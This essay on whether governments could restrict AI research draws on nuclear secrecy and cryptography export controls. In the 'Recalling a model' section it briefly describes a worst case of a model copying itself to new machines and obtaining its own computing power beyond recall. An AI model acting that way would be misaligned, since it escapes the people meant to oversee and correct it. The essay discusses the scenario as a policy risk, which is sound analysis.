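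Governments could instead try to prevent anyone from training a model that can do AI research. Scher suggests that a rule might limit code to 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors would need a reliable way to check a model's training data, which does not yet exist. They would also need tests that establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, which Scher concedes nobody can currently do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI research abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow. The rule would also have to take effect before companies had trained such models.

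The remaining control is to stop the spread of weights, the parameters of a trained model. Anyone who has the weights needs only chips and ordinary software to run the model. Companies could improve their security, and governments could restrict publication. As a precedent, Scher cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, which added software for breaking into computers to its control list in 2013. This control can work only while companies can keep the weights secret, and Scher doubts that corporate security would hold against a well-resourced state.

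### How late is it?

Many companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long these open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each open model, the delay runs from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a composite index to the day the open model's weights were released.

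| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed model. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about four months, based on how long a task open and closed models can complete.

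Ergo's score equals that of Claude Fable 5, the model that made METR's participants 1.8 times as fast as those with an older model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher. The index measures general ability, so either might be worse than Fable 5 at speeding up training code. But it is probably too late to stop the circulation of models that substantially help human researchers, and certainly too late to stop companies from training them.

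Governments may still have time to restrict models that could run a research programme without people. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, and the lag stays between three and six months, anyone could download such a model by mid-2028 at the latest. Governments would have to restrict training before then, or at least have a rule on publishing weights ready when the first such model appears. Raschka notes that companies may reach these scores earlier with private models. That would give governments somewhat more time, provided companies told them what they had trained.

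Restrictions on weights also have opponents. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it. Mozilla's case for open models includes speech software for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and a program that diagnoses cassava disease offline on a farmer's phone. A rule covering only models that can do AI research would not affect small models like these, but it would be a much greater burden on Kimi and Ergo, which compete directly with the closed models.

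### Recalling a model

Barnett argues that governments should stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because a model may be impossible to withdraw afterwards. A developer could delete the model but could not prove to other governments that no copy survived. Training places copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer could also keep a secret copy more easily than an outsider could steal one, so monitoring that began after training might be too late.

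Barnett rates both developing and releasing such models as almost impossible to reverse. He considers evasion of chip monitoring reversible, since governments can inspect the chips more closely or switch them off. The worst case he considers is a model that can copy itself to new machines and obtain its own computing power. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the global internet, and warns that even these might fail. Governments might get no warning, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it.

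He argues persuasively that copies can't be recalled. It is less clear how much harm a copy could do, because it still needs chips to run. If Matthew Barnett is right about the shortage of computing power, a stolen or downloaded model would not be enough to make a small group productive.

The MIRI agreement's limit of sixteen unmonitored H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, would give a group 1,280 gigabytes in total. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it would take up 1,100 gigabytes. That is nearly all the memory, so the group would have to stop its AI researchers whenever it wanted to run an experiment.

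If the group compressed the model to half a byte per parameter, it would fit on eight chips. At 40% of their full speed, those chips could do enough arithmetic for about 29,000 tokens a second. Memory would slow them down a good deal, but even at a tenth of that rate, they could run about fifty agents, each writing more than fifty tokens a second day and night. The other eight chips would be free for experiments, and eight chips would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations that Barnett studied.

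## What did nuclear secrecy achieve?

If a small group with eight chips can make useful discoveries, a ban would have to stop new methods from spreading as well as limit chips. The longest attempt to contain scientific ideas in this way has been nuclear secrecy. Scher and colleagues expect governments to draw on their experience of restricting nuclear research, and point out that the United States still limits what people may publish about it. Critics argue that secrecy failed, because the Soviet Union built a bomb anyway.

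### Physicists who censored themselves

Scientists began nuclear secrecy before governments did. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium nuclei by hitting them with neutrons, a process that physicists named fission. If each fission released more neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, and a fast enough chain reaction would make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to keep this research from Nazi Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his attempt.

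When Szilard first suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" By March 1939, experiments at Columbia had shown that fission does release neutrons. Szilard and his friends then proposed a compromise. Physicists outside the dictatorships would still submit papers, so that journals could record who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

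Fermi reluctantly went along, and leading British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They believed only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting the plan, and doubted everyone would keep to it. If they stayed silent while others published, they might lose credit and funding for their work on nuclear power. An inaccurate press release had also led them to think the Americans had already published. In April they reported that each fission releases three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), and the plan collapsed. The French result prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

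Szilard kept persuading people one at a time. In 1940 he held back his own paper on how a reactor might work, and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. That June, however, Berkeley researchers who had not noticed the connection with fission published a paper in the *Physical Review* on the first step towards making plutonium.

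The Berkeley paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors asking them to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. Breit told the editors he expected the papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), the *Physical Review* had withheld 18 papers by the end of the war and printed many of them in April 1946. Two of the papers reported the discovery of plutonium, and two of their authors shared a 1951 Nobel Prize for the work.

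The 1939 plan failed because a single rival group could defeat it by publishing. The 1940 plan worked after German troops had defeated France, and it depended on the *Physical Review*, whose editor saw nearly every important American physics paper. AI has no equivalent, since researchers can post papers or code online without an editor's approval. But an AI ban could easily copy Breit's promise to preserve credit, which would remove one of Joliot's reasons for refusing.

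### A measurement and a missing topic

Weart suggests that keeping one measurement secret might have changed the war. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could work as a moderator. Fermi thought it absurd to keep the figure secret but did so at a senior colleague's request. German physicists measured a much higher absorption, gave up on graphite, and never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water.

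In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), Park, Herzele and Koeth make a good case that the secret mattered much less than this. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that the German graphite really was poor. It contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Its neutron absorption was 7.7 millibarns, barely under the 7.8 that a German physicist had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. The figure for the best American graphite was 4.1.

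The Americans got that graphite by finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, heating it to about 3,000°C and giving the work top wartime priority. Germany was short of coke even for making steel. A German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron in 1941 without American help, but the army still concluded in 1942 that producing purer carbon was practically impossible. Fermi's figure might have encouraged the Germans to keep looking, but it would not have given them the graphite.

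Secrecy also gave outsiders a clue that weapons work was under way. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and published the result in the *Physical Review*. According to the science news site Scientific Russia, Flerov was serving in the Red Army in 1942 when he saw some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

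His inference was right, but Soviet spies had probably already told the leadership most of it. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that a British report on how to build an atomic bomb had reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was approaching the city and the head of the secret police suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after further intelligence arrived about German work.

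### The born-secret rule

After the war, Congress replaced the physicists' voluntary system with law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category of nuclear information, Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept it while allowing private companies into nuclear power. The 1954 act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
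- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Restricted Data includes everything on these subjects that the government has not specifically removed from the category. The information is secret from the moment it exists, so people call it "born secret". Other information becomes classified only if an official decides to classify it, and officials can do that only if the government owns, produces or controls it. But a physicist who worked out a better bomb design at home, with no government money and no security clearance, would have created Restricted Data and could commit a crime by publishing it.

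The rule has affected private research. Around 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, applied it to KMS Industries, a Michigan company that wanted to produce energy by firing lasers at fusion fuel. The commission first told the company to stop, but later let it continue at its own expense under a contract that gave the government control over what became public. The Research Controls division in the MIRI treaty could supervise controlled research in much the same way.

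The Department of Energy now decides what to declassify, jointly with the Defense Department when the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons. It must first find that publication poses no undue risk to national security, because a mistaken release cannot be undone. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a large amount of nuclear information in the 1990s. Her successors returned to greater secrecy but could not take back what she had released, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in a review of Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), the standard history of the subject.

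Anyone who passes on Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. Someone who only had reason to believe it would have that effect can go to prison for up to ten years. The 1946 act allowed the death penalty in some cases. The government can also ask a court for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance.

Officials have found it hard to apply such a broad rule sensibly. According to *Born secret* (2021), another review of Wellerstein's book, they had thousands of copies of *Scientific American* burned in March 1950 over an article on the hydrogen bomb, even though other publications had already reported the statements they objected to. World History Encyclopedia's *Restricted Data* describes the censors in his book as deeply torn, with no coherent scheme for deciding what to keep secret. The rule first protected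 an American monopoly and later served to slow the spread of weapons to other states, according to a review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo.

### The *Progressive* case

The rule's hardest test came from a small political magazine in Wisconsin, *The Progressive*. It went as follows:

1. In 1978 the magazine asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former air force pilot, to write about nuclear secrecy. He had little scientific training and no access to secret documents. Over several months he read encyclopedias and magazine articles, toured weapons plants and interviewed scientists, then pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works.
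2. In early 1979 the magazine sent his sketches to the Department of Energy to check their accuracy. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused.
3. The government went to court. On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked publication, and on 26 March he issued a longer injunction. He doubted that the article would let just anyone build a hydrogen bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country do so faster. If he wrongly allowed publication, he reasoned, the harm might be nuclear war, which no later court could undo.
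4. Other people kept finding the same information. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with sensitive design details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government had declassified it by mistake.
5. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, set out his own version of the secret in a letter to a senator. On 16 September a Madison newspaper printed it.
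6. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

The appeal ended without a ruling, because the case had become pointless. American courts have not settled whether the government may constitutionally classify information at the moment someone creates it, or whether it can enforce that rule against a private citizen who never saw a secret document.

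The lawsuit revealed information. Morland had pieced his account together from hints and could not be sure it was right until the government told a court that it was too dangerous to print. Four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to another senator that the government's own court papers had confirmed sensitive points. Officials classified their letter too, but a student newspaper printed it. The four later wrote a book on the case, *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981).

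Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the design had really been a secret if someone like Morland could uncover it. In one sense it had not, since a determined amateur needed only a few months. But he already knew that a working hydrogen bomb existed, which made the search much easier. Publishing the design in a magazine also had no obvious effect on the spread of hydrogen bombs. A country would still need a working fission bomb to set one off.

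### Why did so few countries build the bomb?

The Soviet Union got around nuclear secrecy through both independent discovery and spying. In 1941 the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium. According to Holloway, they relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published in 1940. Peierls had used the same method in the secret memorandum that persuaded the British government to take the bomb seriously. Later, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it.

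The Livermore weapons laboratory tested how well secrecy worked. From 1964 to 1967, it had three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons try to design a bomb using only public literature. Its experts judged that the design would probably have worked.

Yet only ten countries are known or believed to have built nuclear weapons, and nine have them now. The scarcity of fissile material explains this much more than a lack of the basic ideas. Even with Fuchs's description, the Soviet Union didn't test its first bomb until August 1949, about two years after its scientists' original target. It had to shut down its first plutonium reactor for a year, and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. By then more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in some way, at least half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

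At the end of the war, the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium. Its scientists then found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and the head of the project said that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years, so this find may have saved at least half as much time as espionage did.

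Skill was another obstacle. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, interviewed American weapons designers and found that much of their work depended on tacit knowledge. This is know-how that people learn by practice and from one another, and can't fully write down, such as judging whether a computer model of an explosion can be trusted. If such knowledge lives mainly in people, each new country has to rebuild a good deal of it, even with the right documents. The times that the first five nuclear states took are consistent with this:

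| Country | Start of full programme | First test | Years, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | August 1942 | July 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 6 |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 10 |

Later nuclear weapons programmes took longer than the American one, even though more information was public each time. Britain took six years, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The later countries also had less money and industry than the United States, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. Libya is a clearer case. It bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but had made little progress when it gave up the programme in 2003.

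MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Something similar has happened on a small scale. Around 2000 the United States tried to resume production of Fogbank, a material used in some of its warheads. It took years to succeed because the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had recorded.

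Many countries also chose not to build a bomb. Some were allies under American protection, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty brought inspections and international pressure from 1970. Secrecy probably delayed several programmes. It may have protected details, such as how to make centrifuges run reliably, better than it protected the basic principle of the bomb. But it always operated alongside controls on material, so we can't tell from the record what it would have achieved alone.

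### Did officials plan to classify AI?

US government officials have apparently compared AI research to nuclear physics. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* (The Free Press, December 2024), the investor Marc Andreessen told Bari Weiss about meetings he had with Biden administration officials in May 2024. He said they told him that the government had taken whole areas of physics out of public research during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics underlying AI. *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (TechCrunch, 2024) reports that the meetings helped persuade him to support Donald Trump.

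He repeated the story in January 2025, and Mind Matters quotes him as recalling the words "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War". His business partner Ben Horowitz gave his own version in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). Horowitz says that when he argued that regulating AI models amounts to outlawing mathematics, a White House official replied that the government could do that, as it had with nuclear physics in the 1940s.

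The two accounts agree on the main point, but they come from business partners with a financial interest in lighter regulation, and neither man identified the official. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen’s description of AI meetings with Biden administration* reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, denied having heard of a plan to limit AI to a few large companies, but his denial does not address classification. MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI czar Sacks blasts Biden ties* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed the story in March 2026, but he was not in government when the meetings took place. No named official seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the remark about classification. The remark may have been an off-the-cuff answer to Horowitz's argument rather than a plan.

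Officials could not have imposed secrecy on private AI research under existing law. Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects, ordinary classification doesn't cover independent private research, and the Invention Secrecy Act applies only to inventions for which someone might seek a patent. Congress would have to pass something like a new Atomic Energy Act.

Horowitz thinks that would be a mistake, because nuclear secrecy "didn't do anything positive" and the Russians copied the bomb part for part. Secrecy did fail to protect the design, but the Soviet programme ran late even though it had the design, so secrecy may still have achieved something. Horowitz also wonders whether classification is why fundamental physics has progressed so little since the mid-20th century, but admits he doesn't know what remains classified.

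### Would similar secrecy work for AI?

Scher and colleagues would normally oppose a ban on research, but they justify this one because they consider superintelligence uniquely dangerous. American officials similarly thought the bomb was so singular a threat that keeping it secret required a special legal category, according to D'Agostino's (2021) interview with Wellerstein. Scher and colleagues also rely on there being few people who can advance frontier AI, and hope that a ban would do little damage outside the field.

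A treaty would have one advantage that nuclear secrecy lacked. The Manhattan Project continued its research in secret, so Fuchs had a finished design to steal. If the treaty stopped the research, spies would have fewer new discoveries to steal. There would also be fewer independent discoveries, because these come from people working on the same problem, as the groups in Paris and New York were in 1939. But someone could still leak methods that AI companies have already developed and kept secret.

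In nuclear physics, others repeatedly found the same ideas that scientists were keeping secret, sometimes within weeks. Secrecy looks no more likely to prevent this in AI. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model 130 days later and described how it had trained it. A ban would reduce the number of people trying to find such ideas, but if AI systems can do the research, a hidden project could use them in place of many of those people.

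**Can officials recognise a dangerous fact?** Nuclear censors could easily identify some dangerous facts, such as the amount of uranium in a bomb, but the Berkeley authors missed the importance of their own result. During the war the US Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of other elements, yet Manhattan Project staff had counted 77 violations by September 1944, according to Flying Cars and Food Pills, a history site. The office was too small to read 13,000 publications in advance.

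Officials screening AI research would have a harder job, because a better optimiser looks like ordinary engineering. They would also have far more to read. Breit's committee could circulate papers by mail, whereas NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. AI software could do much of the reading, but someone would still have to specify what it should look for, and a covert project could use a published list of forbidden methods to decide where to start.

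Nuclear weapons and frontier AI both have a physical bottleneck, since a bomb needs fissile material and a frontier model needs thousands of chips. But people can buy chips, and millions are already in use, while no country could buy plutonium on the open market.

New ideas also affect the two bottlenecks, fissile material and chips, differently. Better bomb designs use less fissile material, but physics sets a minimum, and a country with no fissile material gains nothing from a better design. Better AI algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a given model needs, and nobody knows how far that number can fall. This is MIRI's main reason for restricting research, but it also makes each leak more damaging than it was in the nuclear case, where material controls kept working after the ideas had spread.

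The need for tacit knowledge would help an AI ban for a while. Large training runs fail in ways that experienced engineers learn to anticipate, and part of that skill would fade during a halt of several decades, as MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest for weapons design. But much of the know-how is already in working code. A programmer can install FlashAttention without understanding it, and can ask an AI model for help when something goes wrong. The Soviet Union still had years of mining, construction and chemistry to do after receiving Fuchs's description, whereas someone who received a better training method could try it the same day on chips they already owned.

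## Could governments control cryptography and software?

Anyone who obtains a better training method can copy it like any other software, so past attempts to control software may be a better guide to an AI ban than the history of nuclear weapons. The closest case is cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes that keep information secret. Like algorithmic AI research, it produces mathematics and code that one person with an ordinary computer can often use. Between the 1970s and 2000, the US government tried to contain it with secrecy orders, requests to researchers and export licences.

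### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop patent applicants from disclosing their inventions. The Patent Office shows applications on sensitive subjects to the defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts for a year, but the agency can renew it as often as it likes. Inventors who disobey can lose their right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

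Just over 6,000 secrecy orders were in effect in September 2022, according to Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. Most seem to cover inventions that the government funded or owns, but in many years a few dozen new orders go to private inventors.

In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a government order that barred him from discussing his research on an encryption device he had designed. His chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. A group of private inventors in Seattle received a similar order the same month for a voice scrambler and got it lifted after going to the press.

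A later order was even less practical. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office tried to suppress a method of proving one's identity without revealing a password. Its three inventors were Israelis who had developed it in Israel and already lectured on it abroad. The government soon withdrew that order as well.

The act would be a poor model for an AI ban because researchers can post a paper online or keep a method as a trade secret without going through the Patent Office.

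### Asking researchers to hold back

In July 1977 an employee of the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes, wrote to an engineering society to warn that presenting cryptography papers at its upcoming conference might violate arms export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Most of the speakers went ahead after taking legal advice.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT had just invented RSA, a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and had offered a copy of their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They held the copies back for several months while lawyers considered the warning, then mailed out thousands. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the government could not constitutionally use the export rules to require licenses for cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed.

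The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried cooperation. In 1981 a study group that included academics and the NSA's general counsel recommended that authors send their papers to the agency before publication. Authors could ignore the agency's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers submitted papers during the 1980s, and the NSA asked for changes to only a few.

Keeping a paper unpublished required the cooperation of everyone who had a copy. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper in which its researcher Ralph Merkle described new encryption methods, and Xerox agreed. But a copy had reached John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed the NSA's influence, and he posted it online.

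Secrets lasted longer when fewer people were working on the problem. IBM's designers discovered a powerful way of attacking codes, now called differential cryptanalysis, by 1974 and kept it secret after talks with the NSA. Two Israeli researchers found it independently and published it in 1990, about sixteen years later. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's code-breaking agency, worked out the equivalent of RSA in 1973, but the MIT group rediscovered it only four years later without knowing of his work.

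Both discoveries came from a time when very few people outside governments studied cryptography. AI has far more researchers, so a similar secret would probably not last as long.

### The export rules and their retreat

Until 1996, US law treated encryption software as a weapon, and anyone exporting it needed a licence from the State Department. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually had to weaken it for foreign customers.

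In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Friends put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

The rules also had a loophole, because a program on a disk needed a licence but the same text in print did not. MIT Press published the PGP source code as a book in 1995. For a later version, someone legally carried thousands of printed pages out of the United States, and volunteers in Europe scanned them and rebuilt the program.

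The limit on exports was partly numerical. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily get permission only for software with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys that an attacker must try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could test about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

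| Key length | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 9 days |
| 128 bits | About 10^20 years |

Faster computers made the export limit useless to honest customers within a few years. The thresholds in the MIRI treaty would weaken in a similar way, but mostly because of better algorithms.

The US government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved responsibility for civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In January 2000 Commerce let companies export most retail encryption products, whatever their strength, after a single review, and let people post publicly available source code online if they notified the government.

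American companies had complained that they were losing sales, and foreign products were easy to find. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The lawsuits discussed below added to the pressure.

Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, and Susan Landau have argued that the controls delayed the wide use of strong encryption, because companies preferred to sell one product everywhere. The mathematics still spread freely. Delaying the use of AI could be very useful, but governments can do that by limiting large training runs, without restricting papers.

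### What *Bernstein* and *Junger* decided

The opinions in two court cases from this period decided much less than is often assumed. The cases are reputed to have established that code is free speech and that the US government therefore can't control it.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence for the source code, his instructions in English, and his academic paper. They dropped the claim about the paper in 1995, after he sued. A district court ruled for him under both the State Department's rules and the later Commerce Department rules.

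In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the Commerce rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) wrote in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that the rules required scientists to get a licence before publishing and gave officials "boundless discretion", since the only test was whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. She also found that the rules lacked procedural safeguards. The department had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

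Fletcher's reasoning was narrower than the district court's. The panel considered source code expressive because programmers write it for other people to read, but it did not extend this conclusion to all software. It objected mainly to how the licensing scheme worked, and left open whether a better-designed one could survive.

The decision also did not last. In September 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing by a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge dismissed the rest of the case after officials said they would not enforce the rules against Bernstein. *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)*, an entry in an American encyclopedia of free-speech law, still calls the district court's ruling the leading case on encryption,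 but a district court's decision does not bind other courts.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. Without one, he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but not the electronic version. Chief Judge Boyce Martin wrote for a unanimous appeal court in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment's protection of free speech extends to source code.

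Junger won only that point. The court left the export rules in place and sent the case back to the lower court, which would first have to decide whether he could challenge the amended rules at all. Martin also wrote that national security can outweigh free speech, and that courts should consider what code does as well as what it expresses. He chose a middle level of scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it in a "direct and material way".

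In 2001, another appeals court agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* that code is speech, but still upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Supreme Court has never decided how far the First Amendment protects source code.

### Could the United States ban publication of AI methods?

A law requiring AI researchers to get permission before publishing would be a prior restraint, and American courts strongly presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Courts would be most likely to uphold a licensing scheme if Congress clearly defined what officials may refuse. The Supreme Court has also required safeguards in other licensing cases, chiefly that the censor decide quickly and that the speaker can get a prompt court ruling.

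The MIRI agreement's Article VIII would probably be a poor basis for such a law. Officials who can refuse any paper that might "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence have nearly as much discretion as the officials in *Bernstein* had. The decision might also be made by an international body, which an American court could not overrule. Congress could fix some of these problems by listing the forbidden methods, giving an American agency a deadline and allowing appeals. It could not use the treaty to avoid constitutional limits, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

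The government can also ask a judge to block a single publication. In 1971, it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but the Supreme Court ruled that it had not justified the restraint. Two justices in the majority would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought a hydrogen bomb design met that test. A paper on a better optimiser probably would not, because other people would have to take many more steps before any disaster could happen.

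Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement would instead make publication a crime. This is not strictly a prior restraint, because nobody would need permission in advance. But courts are also very sceptical of laws that punish speech for its content, and the government would have to show that the law was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling need. It has occasionally succeeded, as in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, even about peaceful ways to settle disputes. But that law left people free to say what they liked independently of those groups, whereas a publication ban would restrict independent speech too.

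A ban on doing research raises a different question, because an experiment is an act. The United States already restricts who may work with dangerous pathogens and requires approval for many experiments on human subjects, and the Supreme Court has not recognised a constitutional right to experiment. A large training run uses thousands of chips and produces a working system that might itself be dangerous. A court would probably treat a limit on such runs much like any other safety rule.

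Small experiments are harder to classify. If someone trains a tiny, harmless model to test an optimiser, the only product that matters is knowledge. A court might see a ban on such experiments as an attempt to suppress ideas, because its purpose would be to stop people from learning something. A proof or an algorithm worked out on paper has an even stronger claim to protection.

Because of these legal limits, American officials might not be able to punish someone for publishing a forbidden paper, even though they could easily find it on the internet. They could probably punish someone for running a forbidden experiment, but would have trouble detecting it. The First Amendment limits only American governments, so China could impose a publication ban without facing a court that could strike it down on those grounds. The United States and China, the two main parties to the MIRI agreement, would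 therefore have very different powers to carry it out.

### Export controls on AI

Governments have since considered using export rules to control AI itself. These rules need no treaty and already cover some research inside a country. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as a "deemed export", so a company may need a licence before letting a foreign engineer read certain documents, even in its own office.

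US export controls don't cover most academic work because they exempt information that is already public and the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists intend to publish. The exemption for fundamental research reflects a policy that President Reagan's administration adopted in 1985. The policy was that the government should classify fundamental research if national security required controlling it, and otherwise leave it unrestricted as far as possible.

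Officials can withdraw the exemption. As Fletcher noted, the Commerce Department denied encryption software the exceptions for public material and fundamental research that applied to other software. A government could also deny AI papers those exceptions, but it would then face the arguments that Bernstein raised.

In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked the public whether it should control a list of emerging technologies. The AI entries included neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision, speech processing and planning, so controlling everything they described would have covered most of the field. Companies and universities objected that broad controls would push research abroad.

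The main AI control that came out of this, in January 2020, was much narrower. It covered only software that trains a neural network to recognise objects in satellite images, has a particular kind of graphical interface and meets some other technical conditions. The department needed a description that exporters could apply to their own products, and it had found one for a type of program but not for a field of research.

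In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, and it did not restrict algorithms. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

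China has proposed going further. On 16 October 2026, it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies for export control, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app. It would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

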